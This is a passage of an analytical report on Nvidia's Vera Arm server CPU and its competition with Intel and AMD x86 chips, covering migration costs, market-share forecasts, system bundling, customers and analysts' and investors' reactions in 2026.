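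Almost no operator moves everything to Arm at once, so operators end up with both x86 and Arm servers. They have to build and test two versions of each program and keep enough spare machines of both kinds. They can move a running virtual machine between two similar x86 servers, but not from an x86 server to an Arm one. If even one program in a group still needs x86, they have to keep some x86 servers for it.

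Google's migration shows that moving to Arm can take little work for a company with its own source code. By October 2025, its engineers had ported about 30,000 packages with little more than one change per package, and fewer than 400 of those changes adapted program code.

Google still has more than 70,000 packages to move to Arm, which is more than it has moved so far. The package count understates its progress, though, because Gmail and YouTube use vastly more computing than a typical internal tool. It makes sense to start with the few programs that run on the most machines, since they take about as much work to port as other programs and save much more.

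Cloud companies can also move some of their customers' work to Arm without asking the customers to port anything. Customers of Amazon's database service send queries and get back answers, and Amazon can decide which CPU runs the database. Customers who rent a virtual computer and install their own programs have to port them themselves, which is why Amazon offered early discounts on Graviton.

### Why other companies move more slowly

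On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced servers that should make Vera easier for ordinary companies to buy. The Vera RTX Pro line puts Vera in air-cooled, standard-sized machines with two or eight of Nvidia's RTX Pro GPUs. Previously, customers could get Vera only in Nvidia's large racks, which need liquid cooling and far more power than many company data centers can supply. Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others plan to sell the new servers in the first half of 2027. According to Martin, Nvidia's existing RTX Pro servers have used Intel and AMD CPUs, so each Vera version could take a sale from one of them.

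C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, a company that installs Nvidia systems for businesses, expects "a heavier lift initially". He told Martin that most companies choose a standard and keep it until another has proved itself. Many are new to Arm and comfortable with x86. Howdyshell thinks Vera could eventually become such a standard. He thinks better performance, price or availability might win some customers sooner, but mostly companies that like to adopt early.

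Howdyshell's doubts are more convincing because his business sells Nvidia's products. They also fit what porting involves. A hospital that buys a Vera RTX Pro server for AI may find that the AI software runs well but its backup, security and monitoring programs have no Arm versions. Its staff would have to replace those programs or treat the new server as an exception. That work could easily cost a company with 20 servers more than it saves by moving to Arm, while Amazon spreads the same work over an enormous number of machines.

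Nvidia has not shown that Vera makes these servers better than the x86 versions. Its advertised speedups compare an RTX Pro server with x86 servers that have no GPUs. Most of the speedup probably comes from the GPUs, and a customer could get that much while keeping a Xeon or an EPYC.

The CPU shortage may matter more than any benchmark. If a company can get a Vera server in two months but must wait much longer for an x86 one, porting its software to Arm becomes more attractive. But companies that buy Arm servers only because x86 is scarce may return to x86 when supplies recover, unless they have ported enough programs by then to stay on Arm.

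### Could Arm reach 45% by 2030?

Arcuri and colleagues expect Arm's share of server CPU units to rise from about 15% at the end of 2025 to 40–45% in 2030. They expect its revenue share in 2030 to be higher, near 50%, because CPUs for AI systems cost more than average.

UBS's figures suggest that this doesn't require ordinary companies to give up x86 in large numbers. The bank expects about 20 million host CPUs in 2030, the vast majority of them Arm, and about 13 million standalone CPUs for AI, split evenly between Arm and x86. Its long-term trend for ordinary servers points to about 44 million chips. The table shows how many ordinary servers Arm would still need to win if "vast majority" means 90%.

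| Server CPUs in 2030 | All chips | Arm chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts in AI systems | 20 million | 18 million |
| Standalone CPUs for AI | 13 million | 6.5 million |
| Ordinary servers | 44 million | 6 to 10 million |
| Total | 77 million | 31 to 35 million |

Arm would need only about 14–23% of ordinary servers, not much more than its share of them in early 2026. The 44 million figure may also be too high, because UBS's revenue forecast and its estimate of x86 prices together imply fewer ordinary servers. In that case, Arm could reach 40% almost entirely through AI systems.

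The forecast mostly depends on how many AI systems customers buy and whether Nvidia, Google and Amazon keep using their own CPUs in them. The three companies seem likely to do so, but demand for AI systems is much less certain. If AI spending disappoints, Arm's share would fall short of the forecast even if every company ported its software on schedule.

The experts UBS interviewed also had doubts about Arm. Some of its software may not be mature until about 2028, and translating x86 programs can add delays. They considered x86 better at running several threads per core, which helps when many agents share a chip. Vera partly addresses this by running two threads per core, but most cloud companies' Arm chips run only one.

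Even if UBS is right about Arm, x86 suppliers would ship 42 million to 46 million chips in 2030, well over 50% more than in 2025.

### Is Vera a rival to x86 or to Graviton?

*Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* (Liang, 2026) suggests that Nvidia's real targets include Amazon and Google, which design their own CPUs. *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* (Liang, 2026) argues that Nvidia needs cloud companies to adopt Vera at scale to challenge Intel and AMD.

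There is a good technical case for the first view. Amazon's and Google's programs that already run on Arm should need little work to run on Vera, apart from testing and tuning. The programs still on x86 are harder to move, and many belong to cloud customers who need x86 for software they can't recompile, so Vera is no use to them either. In Amazon's ordinary cloud business, Vera could therefore most easily take work that Graviton already does or could do.

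Amazon has little reason to buy Vera, because it would have to pay Nvidia's profit margin, which it designed Graviton to avoid. At an estimated $5,000 a chip, Vera would have to do much more work than a Graviton, or do it much faster, to justify the higher price. It might do so for AI agents, when expensive GPUs sit waiting for the CPU, but that seems unlikely for web servers and databases. Google and Amazon also have their own host CPUs for their AI chips.

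Vera has a better chance with large buyers that have the engineers to port their software but no general-purpose CPU of their own. Intel and AMD can't rely on old software to keep these customers. Meta is the most important, since DIGITIMES expected it to become the world's largest server buyer in the fourth quarter of 2026 while it took delivery of large numbers of Grace machines. The AI developers that received the first Veras, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are in a similar position. At these companies Vera competes with EPYC and Xeon, and increasingly with Arm's own chip.

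## How does selling whole systems help Nvidia, and how can Intel and AMD answer?

Nvidia sells most of its CPUs inside GPU systems, so customers don't choose between them and a Xeon or an EPYC. Nvidia's main rack for 2026, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A customer who orders one buys no x86 host CPU.

### The host CPU comes with the GPUs

The CPUs are a small part of what that customer pays. Kress told analysts in August that Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data center had grown from about $18 billion with its Hopper GPUs to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She also said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. These figures imply roughly $113,000 of revenue per GPU. There is one Vera host CPU for every two GPUs,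 so at analysts' estimated price the CPU accounts for about $2,500 per GPU, or about 2% of that revenue.

Few customers would pick a GPU system for its CPU, which makes up so little of the total cost. That small share also means Intel and AMD can't win the order by cutting prices. Even if Intel gave its Xeons away, they wouldn't fit in an NVL72, so Intel or AMD has to persuade the customer to buy a different system.

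Nvidia itself sells a Rubin system with x86 CPUs. Its DGX Rubin NVL8 uses two 64-core Xeons to manage eight Rubin GPUs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Noch ohne NVLink* (2026). Nine of these machines would have the same 72 GPUs as an NVL72, but with 18 Xeons instead of 36 Veras. Each Vera in a GPU system therefore displaces about half an x86 chip.

UBS forecast that Nvidia's GPU systems would use 3.66 million Nvidia CPUs in 2026. With Xeon hosts, the same GPUs would need about 1.8 million chips, equal to 9% of the EPYC and Xeon SP chips shipped in 2025. Much of that 1.8 million is growth Intel and AMD have missed, since their sales of host CPUs for Nvidia GPUs have fallen by far less than that.

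In standalone servers, Nvidia has to win on price, performance or delivery time, and some of its advantages in GPU systems disappear.

### Where the fast link helps

Vera's NVLink-C2C connection to Rubin GPUs carries up to 1.8 terabytes per second, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia launches Vera CPU for agents* (2026). That is twice as much as Grace's link carries. Xeon hosts use PCI Express, the industry standard, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8* (2026) reports that Xeon 6 still has version 5.0. If two GPUs share Vera's link equally, each gets about seven times what a standard PCI Express 5.0 connection can carry.

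As with Grace, the link lets a GPU use the CPU's memory. This helps when a model's working data outgrows the GPU's own memory, as can happen in a long agent session, but the faster link makes less difference when everything fits. A Xeon host can partly make up for its slower connection with more memory. Intel advertises up to 8 terabytes, or one terabyte per GPU in an eight-GPU machine, while a Vera can have at most 0.75 terabytes for each of its two GPUs.

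A standalone Vera has no GPU at the other end of this link. It reaches GPUs over the data center's network, as a Xeon or an EPYC would. So Vera lacks its most distinctive advantage in the servers where it competes directly with x86.

Nvidia's software doesn't tie customers to Vera either. CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, keeps many customers on Nvidia GPUs, but it works with x86 host CPUs too. Intel's Xeon 6 also supports Dynamo, Nvidia's software for dividing AI work among the processors in a cluster.

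Convenience probably matters more. Huang said on the August call that customers could "mix and match" parts but that most companies lacked the skills or the desire. About half of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from customers other than hyperscalers, including smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses. A customer without engineers who can design an AI data center will often buy Nvidia's whole system, which includes Vera.

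### Who is buying Vera without GPUs?

At least four large customers have announced that they will use standalone Veras.

| Customer | Announced in 2026 | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | August | Not specified, but part of a deal that includes 2 million GPUs |
| SpaceXAI | August | Agents based on its Grok models |
| CoreWeave | September | Sandboxes for agents and for training |
| Oracle | October | Computers that its cloud customers can rent |

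The SpaceXAI plan comes from Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*. CoreWeave, a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, describes racks of 128 Veras, half as many as in Nvidia's densest rack (CoreWeave, 2026). It also reports that sandboxes start more than three times as fast on Vera as on an unnamed x86 CPU.

Oracle's deployment looks most like a traditional CPU sale. Tom's Hardware's *Standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs land in Oracle Cloud's multi-gigawatt deployment* calls it Nvidia's first standalone CPU push into hyperscale data centers. In early tests, Tom's Hardware found that Vera had more than twice the memory bandwidth of a server with two of Intel's 128-core Xeons, so it may interest customers with large databases even if they don't run agents.

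Amazon is the surprising buyer on the list, because it already has its own Arm CPU, Graviton. Kress didn't say how many standalone Veras Amazon is buying, and a company taking 2 million GPUs could add a few racks of CPUs at little extra cost. The deal is therefore weak evidence that Vera will replace many Gravitons or x86 chips at Amazon, but it shows that a cloud company with its own Arm CPU may still buy Vera.

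Other customers have committed to less. In June, IT-Online listed Anthropic, OpenAI, ByteDance, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and the New York Stock Exchange among those "exploring" Vera, which could mean anything from a trial to a large order.

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro also offer standalone Vera servers, which gives Nvidia access to companies that have bought Xeon servers from these vendors for years. In *HPE’s Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet*, Burke (2026) reports that HPE's John Carter liked that Nvidia had picked specific kinds of work for Vera rather than going after everything at once. Ian Buck similarly said in March that a single 88-core chip couldn't serve the whole world.

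### Money for customers, and $390 billion for suppliers

Nvidia also helps some customers pay for their data centers. Kress said that AI developers' demand was growing faster than their finances could support. By August, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. The Ohio campus will serve OpenAI and host only Nvidia's computing systems. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is backing it with $105 billion in credit guarantees. If Nvidia's backing gets a data center built, Nvidia is also well placed to supply the CPUs for it.

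Nvidia has made even larger promises to its suppliers. At the end of October 2026, it had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity over several years, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. The suppliers include TSMC, which makes chips; Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which make memory; and companies that package finished chips or make the small boards they sit on. Long-term memory purchases accounted for most of the latest increase.

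Nvidia expects to fulfill $69 billion of the commitments by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 and the remaining $118 billion later. The total covers all of Nvidia's products, so it doesn't show how many Veras the company can make. The commitments are also a risk, because Nvidia could owe money for parts it doesn't need if spending on AI falls.

While parts are scarce, though, the commitments give Nvidia an advantage over AMD, which also relies on TSMC and needs memory and packaging for its own systems but can't use the capacity Nvidia has reserved.

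This doesn't guarantee that customers can get standalone Veras. Burke reported in June that Nvidia was promising plenty of supply, but in August Kress expected company-wide shortages to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028. If Nvidia runs short of Veras, it has a strong reason to put them in GPU systems first, because a standalone Vera brings in perhaps $5,000, while a Vera in an NVL72 helps Nvidia sell more than $200,000 of equipment.

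### Customers that spread their orders

A second supplier gives large buyers bargaining power and a fallback if a product is late. Oracle spreads its orders more widely than most. It offers standalone Veras and NVL72 racks, but also Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin systems with two 64-core Xeons as hosts. It is also installing AMD's AI racks, rents out Ampere's Arm chips, and plans to offer Intel's next Xeon.

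Some of Nvidia's biggest customers are also designing their own AI chips. On the August call, Vivek Arya asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were doing this. Huang replied that many custom chips only run finished models for one cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work and are available in every cloud. These companies may keep buying from Nvidia, as Huang expects, but whenever one uses its own AI chip instead of an Nvidia system, it can again choose the host CPU. Google and Amazon increasingly choose their own Arm CPUs, and OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC.

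Nvidia also sells GPU systems with Xeon hosts, which limits how far it can push Vera. Intel says Xeon is in the DGX Rubin NVL8 partly because it works with existing AI software. The machine also has the same basic design as Nvidia's previous eight-GPU system, so customers can upgrade the GPUs without moving their other programs to Arm. Nvidia gives up little by letting them stay on x86, since nearly all the money is in the GPUs and the equipment around them.

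### AMD sells whole systems too

AMD can copy Nvidia's approach because it makes both CPUs and GPUs. Its Helios rack combines EPYC CPUs with Instinct MI455X GPUs, so a customer who buys Helios doesn't need Vera as a host. AMD began shipping the GPUs in volume in the third quarter of 2026. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle among the first Helios customers. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to start shipping systems in the fourth quarter.

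But Helios won't replace all the host sales that AMD loses to Nvidia. AMD has about 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for 2027. If its systems need about as much power per GPU as Nvidia's, that is enough for around 1.1 million GPUs. With one EPYC for every four GPUs, AMD would sell about 265,000 host CPUs. UBS forecast almost the same number, which is only about a twentieth of the CPUs it expected Nvidia to put in its own GPU systems.

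AMD therefore also needs to sell host CPUs for other companies' AI chips, and its most important success so far is with OpenAI. Lisa Su said that OpenAI had selected EPYC Turin as the host CPU for its first custom accelerators. OpenAI had received some of the first Vera systems and has close financial ties to Nvidia, so it presumably could have asked for Vera. But timing may explain much of the choice. Turin came out in 2024, while Vera entered full production only in 2026, and engineers have to choose a host CPU well before a new AI system is ready. Nvidia also designed Vera's fast link mainly for its own GPUs, so Vera would have less of an advantage when paired with OpenAI's chip.

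AMD's other strength is the number of server designs that will use its next CPU, Venice. Manufacturers have committed to more than 240, 20% more than for Turin. This doesn't show how many chips AMD will sell, but it does mean that buyers will have far more choice of size, price and manufacturer than with Vera. Cloud companies were deploying Venice in the fourth quarter and planned to rent it to customers from early 2027.

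Su also said that every major server manufacturer planned to offer Helion, AMD's all-CPU rack, and that the first racks would ship in the fourth quarter.

### Intel needs more Xeons

Intel's most urgent problem is supply. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in October that he was "disappointed" the company couldn't meet demand in the third quarter (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Tan expected Intel to keep struggling to match server demand in later quarters.

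Unlike Nvidia and AMD, Intel has its own large chip factories, so it doesn't have to compete with them for all the manufacturing capacity it needs. Those factories still make chips almost entirely for Intel. Its manufacturing division reported $6.7 billion in third-quarter revenue, but Intel subtracted $6.3 billion for transactions within the company (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). A slowdown in PC sales might free some capacity for Xeons that use the same manufacturing process as PC chips.

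Expanding the factories takes money and time. Intel (2026) reports raising $23 billion by selling new shares, to support growth while keeping its finances strong. Intel didn't reserve the money for Xeons, though it separately promised to keep investing in capacity. For comparison, Nvidia's supply commitments grew by $111 billion in one quarter.

Intel also announced plans for a multiyear collaboration with Oracle to expand the use of Xeons in Oracle's cloud. It should cover current chips and the coming Diamond Rapids, which Oracle plans to offer in its new X14 generation of servers. The announcement isn't a firm order, but it gives Intel a large customer for Diamond Rapids that also rents out standalone Veras.

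Intel also has new designs for whole racks. Martin (2026) reports in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements* that they hold more than 46,000 Xeon cores, about twice as many as Nvidia's Vera rack. That number is consistent with 160 of Intel's 288-core chips. Those chips have much slower cores than Vera, so the racks would suit operators who want to run many undemanding agents at once.

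Intel has no equivalent to Helios. Its coming data center GPU, the D-series, is for running AI models efficiently, and the main GPU systems that use Xeons as hosts still belong to other companies. Intel and AMD both want to keep AI software fast on x86. They have combined their CPU improvements for PyTorch, a widely used set of AI programming tools, so that developers can use them on either company's chips.

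### Nvidia as Intel's shareholder and customer

Intel's best chance of getting into Nvidia's most tightly integrated systems may be the deal the two companies announced in September 2025. Intel agreed to build custom x86 CPUs for Nvidia to put in its AI systems and sell, according to Semiconductor For You's *Intel and NVIDIA to Jointly Develop AI Infrastructure and Personal Computing Products*. Intel would also make PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. As part of the deal, Nvidia would buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each. Fortune (2025) reported that this price was 6.5% below Intel's last close but slightly above what the US government and SoftBank had paid.

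Tom's Hardware reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, approved the investment. Nvidia completed it on December 26, 2025, paying the $5 billion in cash for 214,776,632 new shares, according to an Intel filing cited by IBS Electronics (2026). PurePC's *Intel i NVIDIA budują niestandardowe procesory Xeon z technologią NVLink* (2026) puts the stake at about 4%.

The products are taking longer. On Intel's earnings call in early 2026, Tan described a custom Xeon with built-in NVLink, to serve as a host in AI systems. This should remove the slow connection that puts ordinary Xeons at a disadvantage to Vera. But in March, Hardwareluxx found that Xeons still lacked NVLink, and the Xeon hosts Nvidia was using were standard models. In May, Tan said the companies were still working on "exciting new products" (Kundu, 2026, *Intel CEO promises partnership with Nvidia will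 produce "exciting new products"*). Intel's product highlights for the third quarter don't mention the custom Xeon.

Only the PC chip has a reported date. Liang (2026), in *Intel-Nvidia co-developed PC processor to reportedly debut at CES 2028*, expects it in the first quarter of 2028. Around the time Nvidia bought its Intel shares, TechSpot's *Intel and Nvidia's superchip plans blend CPUs, GPUs, and big money* expected the data center product to come first. If that is still the plan, the custom Xeon could arrive in 2027.

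Nvidia can be both Intel's rival and its customer because it makes most of its money from GPUs. Some buyers need x86 for software they can't move, and Nvidia would rather sell them a GPU system with an Intel CPU than lose them to AMD's Helios. Using Intel also lets Nvidia avoid buying host CPUs from AMD, its main competitor in GPUs. Nvidia's 4% stake in Intel is a much weaker reason to help it, because Nvidia's share of an extra $1 billion of Intel profit would be only about $40 million.

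The agreement would let Intel sell CPUs in systems that would otherwise use only Vera, but Nvidia would set the price of the complete system and decide which models come with x86. Nvidia could also steer customers toward Vera whenever their software runs on Arm. The custom Xeon would therefore be most valuable to Intel if many large customers insist on x86, because Nvidia would then risk losing the GPU sale if it replaced the Xeon with Vera.

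## How did analysts and investors judge the threat?

Most analysts who commented on Nvidia's CPU forecast liked it, but few concluded that Intel and AMD would lose sales. Some banks favored both sides. Goldman Sachs, for example, upgraded AMD two weeks before Nvidia's May call and raised its price target for Nvidia right after.

Share prices are a poor guide to how investors judged the threat. Intel's stock closed at $118.96 on May 20, just before the call, and at $119.33 on October 2, according to YCharts' *Intel Corp. (INTC)* (2026). The price moved a lot between those dates and again after Intel's October results, but the clearest causes of those moves had little to do with Vera.

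### The rally before Nvidia's claim

By early May 2026, investors were betting that AI data centers would need much more than GPUs. Intel and AMD shares each rose about 25% in the week to May 8, while Nvidia's rose 8%, as CNBC reported in *Wall Street sees ‘changing of the guard in AI’* (2026). Intel was up well over 200% for the year and AMD had more than doubled, but Nvidia had gained only 15%. The phrase quoted in the headline came from Jordan Klein, an analyst at the bank Mizuho.

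AMD's shares rose that week largely because of server CPUs. On May 5, the company published strong results and nearly doubled its forecast for the server CPU market's growth rate. Goldman Sachs then upgraded the shares from Neutral to Buy and raised its price target, or estimate of what a share will be worth, from $240 to $450. Stocktwits' *AMD Rallies Premarket After Blowout Results* reports that the bank cited AMD's server CPU business. Bernstein also upgraded AMD, and the shares had reached a record by May 11, according to Invezz's *AMD stock hits new high as Wall Street bets on AI CPU* (2026). Goldman's target was 27% above AMD's latest close at the time, but the shares almost reached it within two weeks.

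Intel's gain had less to do with servers. The shares rose 13% on May 5, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was in talks with Intel about making some of its processors, and 14% on May 8, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the two had reached an agreement. Together, those rises come to 29%, more than Intel gained in the whole week, so without the Apple news the shares might well have ended the week slightly lower. The Straits Times' *S&P 500 ends down as chip stocks give up gains* reports that Intel and AMD both fell about 3% on May 7, when chip stocks fell more broadly.

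### Would Nvidia take sales from Intel and AMD?

Mercury's Dean McCarron thought Nvidia's forecast was realistic, and that the company could probably sell considerably more than 4 million CPUs that year if it found the manufacturing capacity. He told Tom's Hardware that he did not think Nvidia could really be called a "new entrant".

McCarron's point makes the $20 billion more believable but less alarming for Intel and AMD, because that figure includes Nvidia's existing Grace business.

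Other analysts put more weight on the competition. *Nvidia analyst reaction*, a roundup of notes from seven banks after the May 20 results, quotes Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank, who said $20 billion would roughly equal the server CPU revenue of either AMD or Intel. That figure is more than either company earned from its main server chips in 2025, but close to the $21 billion Bank of America expected Intel to earn in 2026. Seymore did not say whose customers Nvidia would win. He was also the least enthusiastic of the seven about Nvidia's shares, which he rated Hold.

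Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley wrote that Nvidia's claim to lead in revenue "reverberates through the suddenly overcrowded server CPU trade". On Wall Street, a "trade" is a bet, so Moore may have been warning as much about the number of investors buying the same few shares as about competition for customers.

Ryan Shrout, who once led technical marketing at Intel and now runs the analysis firm Signal65, argued more directly in July that the threat was serious. He wrote that Nvidia no longer treated the CPU as "an attach story", meaning an extra sold with GPUs, and saw it as a market to fight over. He based this on Vera's design and on Nvidia's decision to sell it in ordinary two-chip servers as well as dense racks. This is good evidence of what Nvidia wants, but not of how many x86 customers will switch.

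### Could all three companies grow?

Several analysts took Nvidia's forecast as a sign that overall demand for CPUs was rising. Goldman's James Schneider called $20 billion a strong start for Nvidia's standalone CPUs and wrote that it "points to structurally higher CPU demand" as AI agents spread. On this view, Vera's sales are partly good news for AMD, because AI companies that need more CPUs will buy them from several suppliers.

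Bank of America was optimistic about both Nvidia and the x86 companies. On May 20, its analyst Vivek Arya told clients to focus on Nvidia's "emerging leadership" in CPUs for AI agents and raised his price target from $320 to $350. Three weeks later, the bank forecast a $170 billion server CPU market, and Intel rose 8% and AMD 4% in early trading that day (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Jumps 8%, AMD Rises 4%*). These views are compatible because the bank expects Intel's sales to grow even as its market share shrinks.

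GF Securities, a Chinese broker, also expected AMD's and Intel's x86 chips to keep growing alongside Arm as the server market expanded, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Rumored To Crush Intel And AMD x86 Chips* (2026). HotHardware thought Vera and AMD's 256-core Venice were built for different jobs.

The research firm New Street based its case for Intel on supply instead. In October, it upgraded the shares to Buy because it thought the shortage of server CPUs could last for years (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Rises 5% as New Street Upgrade Cites Server CPU Shortage*). But a shortage protects Intel from Vera only until supply catches up with demand, and the companies are all spending heavily to increase supply.

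These optimistic views depend on AI spending growing about as fast as the market forecasts assume.

### Was Nvidia's forecast proven?

Nick Patience, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, was more cautious. In *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, published on May 22, 2026, he called it "a legitimate open question" whether standalone CPUs would bring in $20 billion as quickly as Nvidia suggested. He noted that AMD, Intel and the cloud companies' own Arm chips were already established. He found Nvidia's account of how agents use CPUs plausible, but thought nobody had yet confirmed it at scale.

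Patience relied on a mistaken answer Huang gave during the call. Nvidia's actual forecast also included the CPUs in its GPU systems, so it was easier to meet and implied less of a direct threat to Intel and AMD.

The banks also disagreed about what the number meant. Schneider described it as at least $20 billion of standalone revenue, while Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo called it total CPU revenue. Both wrote their notes soon after the call, when the confusion was understandable. But some of the strongest early verdicts on Vera were therefore about a business several times larger than the one Nvidia was forecasting.

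Liang, writing for DIGITIMES in July, was instead waiting for cloud companies to adopt Vera at scale as proof. Amazon's and Oracle's later plans to use standalone Veras are a start, but not yet adoption at scale.

The seven banks' notes are also limited as evidence about Intel and AMD, because they were written to advise investors on whether to buy Nvidia shares. Six of the seven recommended buying. For some banks, CPUs were only a small part of the case. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan thought Nvidia's forecast of $1 trillion from Blackwell and Rubin already gave investors a clear view of its revenue, even before they considered Vera.

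### What moved the shares?

The table lists some of the main share-price moves around Nvidia's claim and the autumn results, with the causes news reports gave at the time. Moves in early trading or outside market hours can shrink or reverse by the close.

| Date in 2026 | Share-price move | Reported causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 20 | Intel up 7.4%, AMD up 8.1%, Nvidia up 1.2% | Lower bond yields and oil prices, and hopes for Nvidia's results |
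| May 21 | Nvidia down 1.8% | Investors were not impressed by strong results |
| June 1 | Intel and AMD down about 4.2% before the market opened | Nvidia's new PC chip |
| June 11 | Intel up 8% and AMD up 4% in early trading | Bank of America's CPU market forecast |
| October 16 | Intel and AMD down 3%, Nvidia steady | Investors moving out of AI chip stocks |
| October 26 | Intel up 5%, AMD and Nvidia up 3% | New Street's upgrade of Intel |
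| October 29 | Intel down about 16% after the market closed | A weak forecast and falling PC sales |

The gains on May 20 came before Nvidia's claim, because Nvidia reported its results after the market closed. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) lists closing prices of $447.58 for AMD and $223.33 for Nvidia. Intel and AMD both rose more than the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies and gained 4.5%.

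The next day, Nvidia's shares fell to $219.51, although its results and its forecast for the following quarter beat analysts' average estimates, King (2026) reports in *Nvidia tells skeptical investors that AI is ready to go mainstream*. That morning Nvidia was down about 2%, but the chip index was down only 0.2%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) for May 21. The index could hide larger falls at Intel and AMD, but AMD at least rose over the following two weeks. By June 4 it was up 55% in a month, compared with 17% for Intel, according to Moadel (2026) in *AMD Is Up 55% in a Month and Trouncing Intel*. That puts AMD well above $500, at least 12% higher than on the day of Nvidia's call. Investors would hardly have bid up AMD's shares this much if they had thought it was about to lose customers to Vera.

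Both companies' shares soon dropped back. Early prices on June 11 imply that AMD closed on June 10 at about $452, roughly its price before Nvidia's claim, and that Intel closed at about $107, 10% below its price before the claim.

Malik (2026), in *INTC, AMD Slide Premarket After Nvidia Unveils New PC Processor*, attributes the June 1 fall in Intel's and AMD's shares to the N1X, an Arm-based chip for Windows PCs that Nvidia developed with Microsoft. Huang was also promoting Vera at the same trade show, but Nvidia had announced Vera's main features months earlier. The N1X was Nvidia's first PC processor, and Intel and AMD both depend on PC sales. Intel also said that day that its Diamond Rapids server chip would launch in 2027, which could have hurt its shares but doesn't explain why AMD's fell by the same amount.

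Nvidia published the details of Vera's design in July, at a difficult time for chip stocks. On July 16, falling shares of Nvidia and other chipmakers pulled down markets worldwide, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 1.5%, according to WTOP News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 7/16/2026* (2026). Because Nvidia fell too, investors were not simply moving money from x86 companies to Nvidia. With prices this unsettled, it would be hard to isolate a technical paper's effect on Intel's or AMD's shares.

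On October 16, Intel and AMD fell while Nvidia held steady. That looks more like what fear of Nvidia might produce, but Moadel (2026), in *Intel and AMD Drop 3% as Rotation Out of AI Chip Stocks*, connects the difference to investors' doubts about the cost of building AI data centers. Those doubts might lead investors to prefer Nvidia to Intel even if they knew nothing about Vera.

Intel's fall on October 29 came just after its data center business reported its fastest growth in 15 years. Martin reports that the midpoint of Intel's fourth-quarter revenue forecast was less than 1% below what analysts expected. The profit forecast was much further below expectations, at 25 cents a share instead of 44. Intel also said the slowdown in PC sales would last at least through the first half of 2027, because a worldwide memory shortage was hurting demand.

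### What can share prices show?

AMD's share price can rise even if investors think Nvidia has become a bigger threat, because the price reflects the profits they expect over many years, which depend on the size of the market as well as AMD's share of it. Suppose investors expect a $120 billion CPU market in 2030 and think AMD will have 40% of it, or $48 billion. If Nvidia's announcement then leads them to expect a $200 billion market in which AMD has only 30%, they will expect AMD to sell $60 billion of CPUs, and its shares should rise.

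If Intel can't make enough Xeons, stronger demand may let it raise prices but won't help it sell many more chips. Intel's shares also depend on PCs and on whether companies like Apple will use its factories. Even on the day of Nvidia's claim, the broker XTB (2026) described Intel as still largely "a sentiment trade on the broader semiconductor sector" in the short term, meaning that its price moved mostly with investors' mood about chips in general.

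Nvidia's own share price is even weaker evidence of how investors judged Vera. Analysts expected the company's revenue to exceed $370 billion that year, so $20 billion of CPUs would be only about 5% of it. Investors had also counted many of those CPUs already, as part of Nvidia's GPU systems. The shares' 1.8% fall after the call therefore doesn't mean investors dismissed the CPU forecast.

Share prices over several months are slightly more useful. Intel's price in early October was almost the same as on May 20, so all of its gain for the year to that point came before Nvidia's claim. AMD was up 141% for the year at the end of May and about 129% in early November, according to Malik and Asianet Newsable (2026). Its shares therefore fell about 5% over those five months, even though its data center sales were nearly doubling.

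Fear of Vera may have held back Intel's and AMD's shares. But by May investors had already paid for a lot of future growth, and shares can stay flat for months while profits catch up.

### Were the shares already too expensive?

On May 15, before Nvidia said anything about a $200 billion market, UBS called chip companies' valuations (share prices relative to measures such as profits) "statistical outliers", according to *Intel stock sinks on company-specific concerns, AMD caught in sector-wide sell-off* (Khan, 2026). Intel and AMD shares fell that morning, but bond yields were also rising, conflict involving Iran had pushed up oil prices, and investors were wondering whether Intel's Apple deal was smaller than they had hoped.

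UBS also reported that Intel's share of server CPUs had dropped by 3.7 percentage points in a quarter, and warned that Arm chips and cloud companies' own designs could reduce the profit margins of x86 suppliers. Lower margins can hold back profit even when sales grow. If Intel's server revenue grew by half but its profit margin fell from 30% to 20%, its profit would not change. With CPUs scarce and prices rising in 2026, Intel and AMD had little reason to cut prices to compete with Vera, but that could change when the shortage ends.

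Jonathan Krinsky of the brokerage BTIG compared the rise in chip stocks across the industry with 1999, just before the dot-com crash, and warned that the PHLX semiconductor index could fall by 25% to 30%. By early May the index had risen 66% since the start of 2026, so even a 30% fall from that level would have left it about 16% up for the year.

Intel's shares looked especially expensive by analysts' estimates. The average price target was $83 in mid-May, according to Khan, and Intel closed 43% above that on May 20. Many analysts therefore already expected the shares to fall, whether or not Vera succeeded.

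## Have Intel and AMD lost sales to Nvidia so far?

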